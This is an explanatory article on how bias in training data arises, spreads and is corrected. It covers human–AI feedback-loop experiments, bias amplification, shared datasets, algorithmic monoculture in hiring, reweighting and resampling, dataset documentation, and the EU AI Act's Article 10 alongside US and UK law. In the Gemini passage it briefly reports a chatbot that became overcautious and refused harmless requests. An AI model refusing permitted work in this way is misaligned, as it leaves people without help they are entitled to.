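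Human labels and writing are still partly inside the feedback loop if the people who produce them have learned from AI. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested this on 1,401 participants. They report effect sizes as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

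In the first experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time (d = 0.34). A neural network trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65% of new sets as more sad.

Another 50 people then did the task with the network as an adviser. They gave an answer, saw the network's, and could then change their own. When the network disagreed with them, they switched about a third of the time. More importantly, their first answers changed too. "More sad" rose from 49.9% of first answers before they worked with the network to 56.3% while working with it (d = 0.84), and reached 61.4% in the final block of trials.

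People who worked with another person's answers showed no such change, and when they disagreed, they switched only 11% of the time. To find out why, the researchers mislabelled the source of the answers for two more groups. One group thought the network was a person, and the other thought a person's answers came from AI. Bias grew to about 55% by the end in both groups, so the network's stronger bias and people's greater deference to AI both contributed to the effect.

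In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points on average raised their own error in that direction from 0.6 to 2.7 points (d = 0.28). An accurate algorithm reduced the size of their typical error from 15.0 to 13.5 points (d = 0.32). The two algorithms had equally strong effects, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. In longer follow-ups with 50 people each, the biased algorithm shifted estimates by 5.0 points (d = 0.72) and the accurate one cut errors by 3.6 points (d = 0.64).

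The third experiment, with 100 participants, used the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men made up 85% of the pictures it produced of financial managers. Participants chose the person most likely to be a financial manager from six faces of different races and sexes. Those who saw the generated pictures chose a white man 32.4% of the time beforehand and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that looked at abstract patterns, the rate went from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups' changes was moderate (d = 0.46).

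These experiments follow bias from people to a model and back to people, but nobody trained a second model on the influenced answers, so they do not show bias growing round after round. The researchers also do not know how long the effects last, and some participants in the third experiment may have guessed what the pictures were meant to suggest. Still, viewers saw each set of three pictures for only a second and a half, and such pictures are common. Glickman and Sharot cite an estimate that 15 billion AI-generated images are online, but without a total for all images, this estimate can't be used to calculate their share of new training data.

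### When a skew grows, persists or fades

The survival rate k in the worked example need not be below 1. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, found that the growth of bias depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. If they do, k is 1 and the model passes on a skew without enlarging it, as the patrol does when it follows the recorded shares. If the model tends to give the likeliest answer, the skew grows with each round, as it did when the image labeller turned a two-to-one majority of women cooks into a larger one. The experiments with children's stories support this, since later models got worse faster when the researchers set the earlier ones to choose likelier words.

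Noisy labels also amplify bias. When Glickman and Sharot switched 3% of correct labels to "more sad", their network reproduced a bias of 3 points. When they added the same small bias to random labels, the network classified every set of faces as "more sad", because that was the more common label and it had no other evidence to use.

If k is 1, adding new data that do not depend on the system's outputs gradually removes a skew. If half of each round's data is new and real, the gap from the true share halves every round, so a group that had shrunk to 4.5% would be back at 11.9% after three rounds. If k is below 1, new data only hold the share somewhat below its true level. If the new data are also faulty, such as arrest data that depend on where officers patrol, the share returns to the faulty level.

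Developers can miss all of this if they test a model on data from inside the loop. When Wyllie and colleagues compared each classifier with labels from its predecessor, it seemed almost perfectly accurate and equally fair to every group. Its losses in accuracy and fairness showed up only when they compared it with the original labels, which no model in the chain had produced.

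## How one dataset's categories become a norm for many systems

A dataset's categories can spread well beyond one system's feedback loop when developers who did not make the dataset use it to train or test their own systems. If enough systems are trained on the same examples, whatever is typical in those examples may become a standard for everyone the systems evaluate.

### A standard calculated from data

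An *institutional norm* is a standard of normality that an authority sets and applies, such as a school's attendance rule. The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli, in *Arcana Mathematica Imperii* (2017), argues that a *computational norm* has extended and sometimes replaced this kind of standard. The new norm is "no longer validated from above, but statistically computed from below". In one of his examples, the data analysis company Ayasdi reported 13 playing positions in basketball, based on patterns in data, instead of the traditional five.

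A simple program of this kind flags a person whose measurement *x* is far from the average:

|x − μ| > c × σ

Here μ is the average in the data, σ is the standard deviation, and *c* sets how far from the average a value can be before the program flags it. Suppose a company used to hire people straight from university, so its staff were 23 on average when they joined, with a standard deviation of 2 years. With *c* set to 2, the program will flag every applicant over 27, even if the company dropped its old hiring rule years ago, because μ and σ were calculated from people hired under that rule.

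Pasquinelli stresses that the norms and patterns already in a training set always influence the new norms a program computes, whether or not the examples have labels. Pasquinelli and Joler later wrote, more strongly, that machine learning "automates the dictatorship of the past". The influence of old patterns on new norms is the best-supported part of the argument, and the American hospital algorithm that learned from past spending is one example of it.

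### Foucault's two kinds of norm

Pasquinelli draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who distinguishes two ways of producing a norm in his 1978 lectures, published as *Security, Territory, Population*. In an army or a school, an authority first sets a model of correct behaviour, then trains people to match it and treats those who cannot as abnormal. In public health, officials start by measuring the population. Eighteenth-century officials compared deaths from smallpox across ages and places, took the usual rate as normal, and tried to bring the worst rates closer to it.

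The second kind of norm was already calculated from data, so the contrast between institutional and computational norms is less new than it sounds. Pasquinelli knows that states have long governed through statistics, but he criticizes Foucault for overlooking what happened after the Second World War, when institutions combined their statistics with computer databases. The new element is therefore the automation of the institution's work.

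Pasquinelli's main example of the change is CompStat, the New York police's system for mapping crime. In the late 1980s Jack Maple, an officer in the city's transit police, covered 55 feet of wall with maps of the subway and marked violent crimes, robberies and grand larcenies in crayon, separating solved cases from unsolved. The police department later adopted the method. Its 76 precincts sent in figures every day, and commanders met weekly to look for patterns and check whether arrests were happening where the crimes were. He sees programs such as PredPol as descendants of these maps.

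CompStat supports only half of Pasquinelli's argument, because it added a calculated norm to the institutional ones without replacing them. Its maps showed commanders a calculation of how much crime was usual in each place, but legislators had defined robbery, officers had decided what to record, and commanders chose how to respond. Pasquinelli also reports that New York's crime index fell by 12% in 1994 and that people credited Maple's method. The drop is weak evidence that the method worked, because many other things affect crime, and he warns in a note that such statistics are easy to manipulate.

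### People who change when someone classifies them

A norm calculated from data stays accurate only if the people in the data stay much as they were. In *Kinds of People*, the philosopher Ian Hacking (2006) argues that they often do not. Researchers treat groups such as the poor or the obese as definite classes with definite properties, but the people in them are "moving targets" because studying them changes them. Those changes then alter the classification, an interaction Hacking calls the *looping effect*. He adds that a science sometimes creates a kind of person that in a certain sense did not exist before, which he calls "making up people".

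Something similar could happen with a hiring test. If applicants hear that the test favours people who take risks, they will act more boldly during it. Employers will hire some of them, and a later model trained on those employees' results will associate risk-taking with success, a pattern the test helped to produce.

People can respond in this way only if they know, or suspect, how a system classifies them. Rotterdam's welfare recipients could not tell whether an algorithm had flagged them. Officials who see a secret score can still act on it in ways that change someone's life, but the score is less likely to change how that person thinks of themselves. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people absorbed a model's bias, but the experiments measured changes only in the people making judgements, so they do not show how classification affects the people being judged.

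### A few datasets for many tasks

One dataset's categories can become a general norm only if many developers use that dataset. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Koch, Denton and colleagues measured how common this was in Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning research. For each of 133 research tasks, such as face recognition, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which ranges from 0 (papers use all the task's datasets equally) to 1 (they all use the same one).

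By 2020 the median coefficient was 0.60. A task with ten datasets would have that coefficient if one dataset accounted for 64% of uses and the other nine for 4% each. After adjusting for the size and age of each research community, the researchers estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.11 since 2015. Datasets introduced by twelve institutions, most of them Western, accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

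Researchers also used datasets for tasks other than the ones they were made for. This accounted for about 72% of dataset uses in the median computer vision community, compared with 27% in language processing. Only 7.5% of papers on generating images used a dataset designed for that task. Researchers kept creating new datasets, but other researchers used them less.

Not every field relies on a few shared datasets. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) examined 152 papers on models that analyse data about the Earth's surface and found 401 different test sets. The number of test sets that appeared in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025. Yet the Gini coefficient was 0.51, not far below Koch and colleagues' median, so a fairly high coefficient does not prove that a field shares a standard.

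These studies also count research papers, not products. Researchers often use a popular dataset as a *benchmark*, a shared test for comparing models. A model scores well by reproducing the dataset's labels, so those labels define the correct answer for everyone who competes. Koch and colleagues note that companies increasingly use benchmark results to choose algorithms, which is one way a research standard can reach the public. They also defend some concentration on a few datasets, because researchers cannot compare results without common tests and few institutions can afford to build large datasets.

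### Models that share examples

A dataset can also influence other systems through a model trained on it. Developers often adapt a model that someone else trained on a large collection to their own task, which saves them most of the cost of training.

For the program DeepDream, Google engineer Alexander Mordvintsev took a network trained on ImageNet to recognise objects and ran it in reverse to generate pictures. As Pasquinelli and Joler recount, dog eyes and bird feathers appeared everywhere, because ImageNet has so many pictures of dog breeds and bird species. Dumbbells appeared with a human arm attached. The network had evidently absorbed the dataset's peculiarities, but this does not show that they survive when a developer adapts a network to a new task.

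Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems with shared components fail the same people. They compared the share of people whom every model fails with the share expected by chance:

H = (share of people whom all models fail) / (product of the models' failure rates)

If two models each fail 10% of people independently, they will both fail 1%. If they actually both fail 3%, H is 3.

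In one experiment, the researchers used US census survey data to train separate models to predict employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance. They trained the models either on the same people or on different people drawn from the same source. Across this and two other datasets, using the same examples generally raised H but hardly changed the error rates. In the census data, H was higher for individuals than for racial groups, where it stayed close to 1, so an audit that compared only racial groups would have missed most of the effect.

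Sharing a pre-trained model had less predictable results. The researchers trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models trained only on those photographs were more likely to fail on the same people than models adapted from CLIP, which had been trained on a far larger collection of web pictures. The researchers suggest that CLIP's broader training kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. Models that kept CLIP unchanged and added only a final classifier had more failures in common than models that adjusted the whole network. Reusing a model can therefore spread quirks from its original training data, but it can also reduce the effect of quirks in the dataset used to adapt it.

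### The same applicants rejected repeatedly

Many employers buy screening software from the same few companies. Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* for many decision-makers relying on the same or similar algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can harm the employers themselves, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than their own recruiters.

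In a simplified example, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from a pool with a single outstanding candidate. Each firm's recruiter identifies her half the time, and a shared algorithm does so 70% of the time. If both firms rely on their recruiters, who judge independently, there is a 75% chance that one of the firms hires her. If both use the algorithm, the chance is 70%, because when it misses her, both firms do. Yet each firm is more likely to hire her if it uses the algorithm, whatever the other does. If its rival uses the algorithm, a firm has a 35% chance of hiring her with the algorithm and 32.5% with its recruiter.

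Kleinberg and Raghavan only mention the common concern that a shared algorithm could lock particular applicants out of the market. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for this effect in the records of pymetrics, a company whose software screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications between 2018 and 2022.

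Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random profiles in its own database. This method comes close to Pasquinelli's computational norm, because pymetrics defined a good applicant as one who played like the existing staff.

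The software advised against 42% of applications on average. It advised against every application from 10% of the people who applied for four positions, and from 4% of those who applied for ten. If every decision were independent and every position had the average rejection rate, these figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers calculated a more careful baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and the share of people rejected every time exceeded it for every number of applications.

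Some of that excess would probably occur without shared software. Suppose half of all applicants have a 22% chance of rejection from each employer and the other half have a 62% chance. The average is still 42%, but 7.5% of people who apply to four employers will be rejected by all of them, even if the employers decide independently. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicant quality. They compared their results with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms, where repeated rejections matched the independent baseline. But the CVs in that experiment were designed to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that lead separate employers to reject the same person.

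The software stored applicants' game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone in many applications, regardless of merit.

When the researchers had 495 of the company's models score 939 applicants, every applicant was recommended by at least 52 of them. The company had produced many different standards because each employer supplied different staff as examples. Applicants still had to apply more times than they would have if the models' decisions had been independent. In a simulation where they applied more widely than they really had, it took 25 applications, rather than 10, to bring the chance of rejection by every model below 0.1%.

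Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, question how much harm this does overall. If the numbers of jobs and applicants are fixed, the same number of people will end up without work whether or not employers share an algorithm. Once one firm's top candidate has taken a job, the runner-up can be the next firm's first choice. This argument is sound for firms that hire from a ranked list. It is less reassuring where a fixed cut-off decides who gets through, as in the pymetrics records, or where the number of places is not fixed, as with many loans. It also leaves open whether the same people are left out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan are more convinced by another objection to shared algorithms, that using a single one loses the benefit of varied opinions and rarely selects unfamiliar kinds of candidate.

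### Who still sets the norm

The most direct objection to Pasquinelli is that people in institutions still choose the labels, examples and thresholds. In *Perspectives on algorithmic normativities*, Grosman and Reigeluth (2019) followed a European project to detect threatening behaviour around two Swedish nuclear sites. To get training data, engineers wrote scenarios and acted them out in a field full of sensors, playing intruders and harmless passers-by. They then labelled the recordings frame by frame. They also turned the guards' demand for few false alarms into a numerical target. Grosman and Reigeluth conclude that in both cases the engineers set the norm and expected the machine to follow it.

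The same is true of most systems described so far. Amsterdam's model was trained on caseworkers' judgements, British police chiefs chose the threshold for face searches, and pymetrics set its cut-off at 0.5. The phrase "no longer validated from above" is therefore too strong. But nobody in these institutions decided exactly which combinations of inputs would produce a high score. The engineers in the field defined which scenes were threatening, and the training procedure determined which movements and sounds were associated with them.

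A departure from a pattern is a statistical fact, and it becomes a judgement when an institution attaches a consequence to it, such as an investigation or a rejected application. A man who is two metres tall is far from the average height, but few people would call him abnormal in any sense that matters to his rights. Similarly, μ and σ in the formula for flagging unusual people only describe the data. Grosman and Reigeluth point out that a norm can describe what usually happens or prescribe what should happen, and that the two meanings are hard to separate.

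Many systems look for people who resemble a chosen group, rather than for people who are unusual. According to Pasquinelli, an American intelligence program called Skynet rated 55 million mobile phone users in Pakistan by comparing their phone records with those of known terrorists, a small group that analysts had already selected. His account of norms as patterns and anomalies fits this kind of system poorly.

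One advantage of a shared standard is that outsiders can examine it in one place. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when outcomes depend on one algorithm instead of many. The pymetrics records support this argument, provided that auditors examine each position separately. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators generally look more closely when the ratio falls below 0.8 and the difference is statistically significant. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, 10.6% of them failed this test for black applicants, and those positions had received about a quarter of black applicants' applications. The researchers could find this only because the company gave them its data.

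Correcting a shared standard is harder than inspecting it, because copies remain in use. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) describes a dataset that its publisher took down in June 2019 after a newspaper investigation into privacy. People could still download the data and collections derived from it, and scientists kept using them in publications. Similarly, ImageNet's team removed offensive categories, but this did not change the models that others had already trained on them.

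### Which parts can be tested

Developers can test whether old norms shape new ones by retraining a model on changed examples, as Amsterdam did. Researchers can test whether sharing a standard makes decisions more alike. A better study than the pymetrics one would have several unrelated vendors and human recruiters judge the same applicants, then track how the rejected applicants performed in similar jobs elsewhere. This would help separate the effect of a shared standard from real differences between applicants.

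Whether calculation has replaced institutional authority is partly a factual question too, and the answer will differ between organisations. An investigator can find out who can change the labels or the threshold, and how often staff overrule the output. British police chiefs raised their threshold and then reversed the change, so they clearly still controlled the standard, even though they did not control how the software compared faces.

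Pasquinelli's broadest thesis, an interpretation of history, is that state power and capital now work through the same mathematics. He cites advertisements in which Ayasdi offered one technique both for detecting attacks on computer networks and for improving industrial production. The advertisements show that the technique has many uses. Whether that amounts to a new form of power depends on what one means by power, so measuring more systems will not settle the question.

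## Correcting the data, and what the law requires

A developer who finds bias can limit where people use the system, collect examples from the groups it serves badly, reweight the existing examples, change the label, or generate artificial examples. Limiting use reduces the harm from almost any fault, while artificial examples help with only a few.

### Limiting use and collecting more examples

A company that has tested its skin-cancer software only on lighter skin can sell it for use only on lighter skin. It can do this immediately, without knowing why the software fails for other patients. But those patients don't benefit from the product, and clinics have to decide which patients count as having lighter skin. Buyers may also ignore the limit, as courts did when they used a score designed to predict reoffending to help decide how long sentences should be.

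Collecting more examples can bring the excluded patients into the data, if a shortage of examples is the problem. The new examples should come from different places. If the company gets all its new pictures of darker skin from one cancer hospital, where most patients are seriously ill, the model may learn to treat darker skin, or the hospital's camera, as a sign of cancer. Pictures of healthy and diseased skin from several ordinary clinics would make this less likely. New examples will also repeat the old labelling errors if the same people label them in the same way.

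### Making existing records count for more

Developers who cannot collect more data can weight each record by its group's share of the population divided by its group's share of the data. If a group makes up 20% of the population but only 5% of the records, its records get a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and all the others get 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84.

During training, the program multiplies each example's loss by its weight, which can change the resulting model. A change to the model might cut the majority's error rate from 2% to 1% but raise the minority's from 30% to 45%. If the minority counts for 5% of the average, this lowers the average error rate from 3.4% to 3.2%, so training can accept the change. If the minority counts for 20%, the same change raises the average from 7.6% to 9.8%, so training rejects it.

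Weighting makes estimates less precise. Statisticians express the loss as an *effective sample size*, the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

In the example, the weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 14,700, so the effective sample size is about 6,800. This assumes that the quantity of interest varies about as much within the group as outside it.

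Developers can also *resample*. Using each of the group's records four times has much the same effect as giving each one a weight of 4 and every other record a weight of 1. Developers can instead discard other people's records until the group reaches the intended share. The table compares three ways of raising the group's share to 20%.

| Repair | Records used | Effective sample size | Different records from the group |
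|---|---|---|---|
| Weight the records | 10,000 | about 6,800 | 500 |
| Discard 7,500 records from other people | 2,500 | 2,500 | 500 |
| Collect 1,875 more records from the group | 11,875 | 11,875 | 2,375 |

Only collecting new data adds information about a group. If a model is wrong about 10% of the group's members, testing it on 500 of their records gives a margin of error of 2.6 percentage points, and testing it on 2,375 records reduces the margin to 1.2 points.

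Weighting helps less when a group has fewer records, and it cannot help when the group has none. If the group had only 10 records, each would need a weight of 200, and the effective sample size would fall to about 250. Weights based on group shares also cannot correct for differences between the people who entered the data and other members of the same group. A very flexible network may fit every training example perfectly, and multiplying its losses by four then has no effect because they are all zero. Reweighting can still reduce a particular disparity, as it did at first for Amsterdam's welfare model.

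### Removing records until two datasets match

Simple weighting requires the developer to choose which characteristics to correct. *Feature-Weighted Maximum Representative Subsampling* (Hauptmann and Kramer, 2026) describes a method that compares many characteristics at once. The method needs a second, representative dataset from the same population, but this dataset doesn't have to include the outcome the developer wants to predict.

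The original version of the method trains a classifier to tell which of the two datasets a record came from. It removes the records that the classifier most confidently assigns to the skewed dataset, retrains the classifier, and repeats this until the classifier does no better than guessing. If a few characteristics are very skewed, this can remove many people's records, so the 2026 version gives less weight to the characteristics that most clearly distinguish the datasets.

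Hauptmann and Kramer tested both versions on eight datasets, which they had skewed by discarding 90% of the positive cases from part of the training data. One form of the new version kept more records than the original on five of the eight. Its predictions were slightly worse on average, but none of the differences from the original were statistically significant.

On average, both versions predicted less well than a model trained on the skewed data without correction. On the income data, for example, the average AUC was 0.838 without correction, 0.837 with the original method and 0.836 with the new one. A model trained on unskewed data scored 0.866. Part of the gap between skewed and unskewed data probably comes from the missing positive cases, which removing more records cannot restore.

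This is a poor result for anyone hoping to improve a model's rankings, but it doesn't rule out other uses for the correction. AUC measures only whether a model ranks people in the right order, so it would not show whether a correction had improved the model's estimate of how common the outcome is, which is usually what survey researchers care about. The researchers also reported overall performance rather than error rates for separate groups.

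They then applied the method to a German study of resilience and voting, whose participants came from a university city. Compared with a representative national survey, the study's sample was most skewed on employment, education and occupation. The original method removed 501 participants. The new one removed between 143 and 501, depending on how strongly it discounted the skewed characteristics. The remaining sample appeared closer to the national survey when the new method removed fewer participants.

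That improvement comes partly from how it was measured, because the formula for the distance between the datasets also gives less weight to the most skewed characteristics. The researchers advise against using the most extreme setting, which put nearly all the weight on participants' sex. If education affects how people vote, keeping more graduates in the sample could make the study's conclusions worse.

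### New labels and artificial examples

If the label is wrong, a developer has to change it, because reweighting only changes how much each wrong label counts. Changing the label removed most of the measured bias from the American health-cost algorithm, but this was possible only because hospitals had also recorded patients' illnesses.

Synthetic examples are records or pictures that a program generates to enlarge a small group in the data. One simple method creates a new record partway between two real ones. From a patient aged 40 with a blood pressure of 130 and another aged 60 with a blood pressure of 150, it might create a patient aged 50 with a blood pressure of 140. A developer could turn 500 records into 2,000 this way, but the larger set would still contain information from only 500 people. If none of those people had a rare symptom, none of the synthetic patients would have it either.

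An image generator can add new information if it was trained on other data. It might show the same face in bright and dim light, which would help a face recogniser trained on too few badly lit pictures. But if the generator was trained on few pictures of a group, its output for that group may be poor or repetitive, as it was for most of the racial groups when Wyllie and colleagues trained generators on FairFace. Developers should therefore test the finished model on real people, since a test on generated faces would share the generator's faults.

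### Recording what a dataset contains

Developers can't choose the right repair if nobody recorded how the data came about. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets for datasets*, modelled on the sheets that come with electronic components. The creators of a dataset answer questions about why they made it, whom it covers, how they collected and labelled it, and which uses are unsuitable. The answers inform later users, and writing them may help the creators notice problems.

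There is little evidence that documentation changes what developers do. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) analysed 37 proposed forms of documentation for AI and 22 studies of their use, and found that practitioners often meet obstacles that keep documentation from achieving its goals.

*From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 publications about tools for documenting datasets and describes adoption as stagnant. It attributes this partly to designers building general-purpose tools around their own needs instead of users'. Even automated tools leave work for individual engineers, whose employers may give them no time for it.

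Documentation is very uneven on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets. Among 7,433 documented datasets there, people had completed every suggested section for 86% of the 100 most downloaded, but for only 7.9% of those with no downloads. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues add that documentation usually describes a dataset's structure in far more detail than its social or ethical context, which people often leave blank.

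Health researchers have written more specific recommendations, called STANDING Together. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) lists 29 of them, 18 for people who compile health datasets and 11 for people who use them, and reports that more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed.

Dataset compilers should report where the data came from, which groups they include and what might bias them. Users should identify the groups most likely to have worse health outcomes in the area the product addresses, and check how well the system works for them. The recommendations don't name specific characteristics such as race, because the relevant groups differ between countries. Alderman and colleagues want readers to treat missing information about a dataset's limitations as a limitation. A buyer could apply that rule immediately,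 for example by marking down a product whose maker doesn't state which patients it studied.

Expert agreement on the recommendations doesn't show that they reduce bias. Laws and Cockburn (2025) report in *Data Fit for Health Equity* that British and Australian medical regulators have acknowledged the recommendations, but that adoption still needs work. They also warn that full adoption could be expensive for health systems already short of money. These admissions are somewhat more credible because Laws helped write the recommendations.

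### What inclusion can cost

People may not want to be in a dataset, even one meant to make a system fairer. In January 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr, with measurements of each face and estimates of age and sex. IBM wanted to help researchers make face recognition more accurate for everyone. Two months later NBC News reported that people in the photographs had not agreed to have them used this way.

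The photographers had published the pictures under licences that allowed reuse. Those licences covered copyright, not the privacy of the people pictured, who were often not the photographers. People in Illinois sued IBM under the state's biometric privacy law in 2020. IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition in June of that year.

Consent would not have settled every objection. If face recognition becomes more accurate for black women, police will wrongly match fewer of them, but anyone who wants to track black women will also find it easier. Better accuracy is good for people unlocking their phones, but members of a heavily policed group might reasonably prefer that the police have no face recognition at all.

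Small groups also face greater privacy risks. Duell-Piening points out in Verfassungsblog that outsiders can sometimes extract personal data from a trained model, and that rare records may be the most exposed. She also warns that people who need an essential service may be coerced into answering irrelevant questions to get it.

Developers can overcorrect, too. In February 2024 users of Google's chatbot Gemini found that it drew German soldiers of the Second World War as black and Asian people, and showed America's founders as a similar mix of races. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where showing a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began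 to restore the feature that August.

Raghavan blamed the tuning, so the episode is not evidence that a balanced training set leads to false pictures. The mistake was to apply the same target to every request. When a user asks for a picture of a doctor without specifying a race, a developer can reasonably choose to show variety. But a request for a German soldier in 1943 refers to a particular population, which the picture should resemble.

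### Article 10 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, will require some of these checks for systems it classes as high-risk. These include tools for hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets welfare benefits, some biometric systems, and AI in products such as medical devices.

The Act's main rules on data are in *Article 10*, whose current text the European Commission publishes online. Training and test data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the provider intends the system to be used, a standard that several datasets can meet in combination. The data must be complete and free of errors "to the best extent possible". The Commission's summary omits that qualification, but the summary has no legal force.

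Dataset makers use "representative" in several senses, and this one is closest to fitness for a stated purpose. Rotterdam's fraud model would have had trouble meeting this standard because its training file contained so few young people. But because the standard depends on the intended purpose, a provider can reduce its obligations by declaring a narrower one.

Data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. A hospital model trained in Boston might therefore need further data before a company sells it in Bucharest. According to *Recital 122*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, regulators should presume that a provider has met the relevant data requirement if it trained and tested the system on data reflecting the intended setting. That presumption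 should not excuse a skewed sample, because data from the intended setting can still be skewed, as Rotterdam's was.

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially through feedback loops. They must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. Providers have to state what they assume the data measure, which should make it harder to use medical costs as a proxy for illness without saying so. If a system involves no training, these requirements apply only to its test data.

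### Using sensitive data to look for bias

To compare error rates by ethnicity, a company needs to know people's ethnicity. EU data protection law forbids processing certain sensitive data, including ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. This ban does not cover age or sex, so companies can check for bias by age or sex more easily.

Article 10 originally contained an exception for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), replaced it with a broader exception in a new Article 4a. The new article also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. It permits them to look for bias in this way but does not require them to.

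Mondaq reported that the EU's data protection authorities wanted the exception to let companies use sensitive data only where strictly necessary and where the possible harm from bias was serious enough. Negotiators restored the "strict necessity" standard, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

Under the final text, an organisation must show that it could not correct the bias using other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must also protect the sensitive data, restrict access to authorised people, and record why it needed the data. It may not pass the data to other parties, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

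These conditions protect people's privacy but make some audits harder. Outside auditors may have to send their tests to the company, as journalists did in Amsterdam. A company that deletes its ethnicity data after correcting a bias may have to collect them again to check whether the bias has returned.

Duell-Piening objects that if sensitive data cannot correct the bias, a company will struggle to argue that it needs them for anything except measuring errors. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* similarly argues that an organisation with data on ethnicity may still be unable to build a system that does not discriminate.

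### Later deadlines and older systems

The exception for sensitive data already applies, but Article 10 does not yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and welfare | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
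| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers copies sold later, so a company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged without meeting Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

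### What the Act leaves undecided

In *Systemic Data Bias in Real-World AI Systems*, Falelakis, Dimara and Anagnostopoulos (2026) argue that the Act does not adequately address how bias arises and spreads over a system's life. They object that the Act prescribes no measure of fairness or acceptable level of bias, and gives no guidance on what to do when a provider cannot remove a bias. Providers of most listed high-risk systems also certify their own compliance. A company could therefore examine its data, document what it found and still sell a system that makes far more errors about one group.

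Article 10 of the EU AI Act partly addresses the spread of bias, since it covers several stages from data collection and labelling to feedback loops. The lack of a fairness standard is a more serious problem, but no single number could solve it, because measures of fairness often conflict. A provider can also equalise error rates by making a system worse for the people it serves best. Lawmakers could instead have required companies to publish error rates for each group, so that buyers and courts could judge those rates.

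Falelakis and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticise the checks on systems already in use. They wrote before the Digital Omnibus, which weakened one of those checks. The Commission was due to set a common template for providers' plans to monitor their systems, but now it only has to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

They also point out that software for allocating hospital resources often does not count as a medical device, so it can fall outside the high-risk rules. A European hospital could perhaps use something like the American health-cost algorithm without Article 10 applying, unless a public authority used it to decide who was eligible for care.

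### American and British rules

The United States has no federal law that requires AI developers to document their training data or show that the data are representative. Older laws on credit, employment and privacy still apply when a company uses AI, but people usually have to sue after a decision has harmed them, as the applicants in the Workday case did. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against practices that unintentionally disadvantage a group. Private plaintiffs can still sue over such practices where the law allows.

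Some states have gone further. A California law requires developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their training data, including its sources. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, would require developers of high-risk systems to provide documents such as dataset cards, which resemble datasheets. A description can show that a group is missing, but California's law does not require developers to do anything about it.

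Britain has no equivalent of Article 10, although the government plans compulsory bias tests for police face recognition. Organisations must comply with both the Equality Act 2010, which forbids direct and indirect discrimination, and data protection law, which requires them to use personal data fairly. The ICO's *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?* warns that complying with one does not guarantee compliance with the other.

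Public bodies in Britain also have a duty to consider how their actions affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to check whether its live face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had refused, for commercial reasons, to disclose details of its training data, but the court held that this did not excuse the force.
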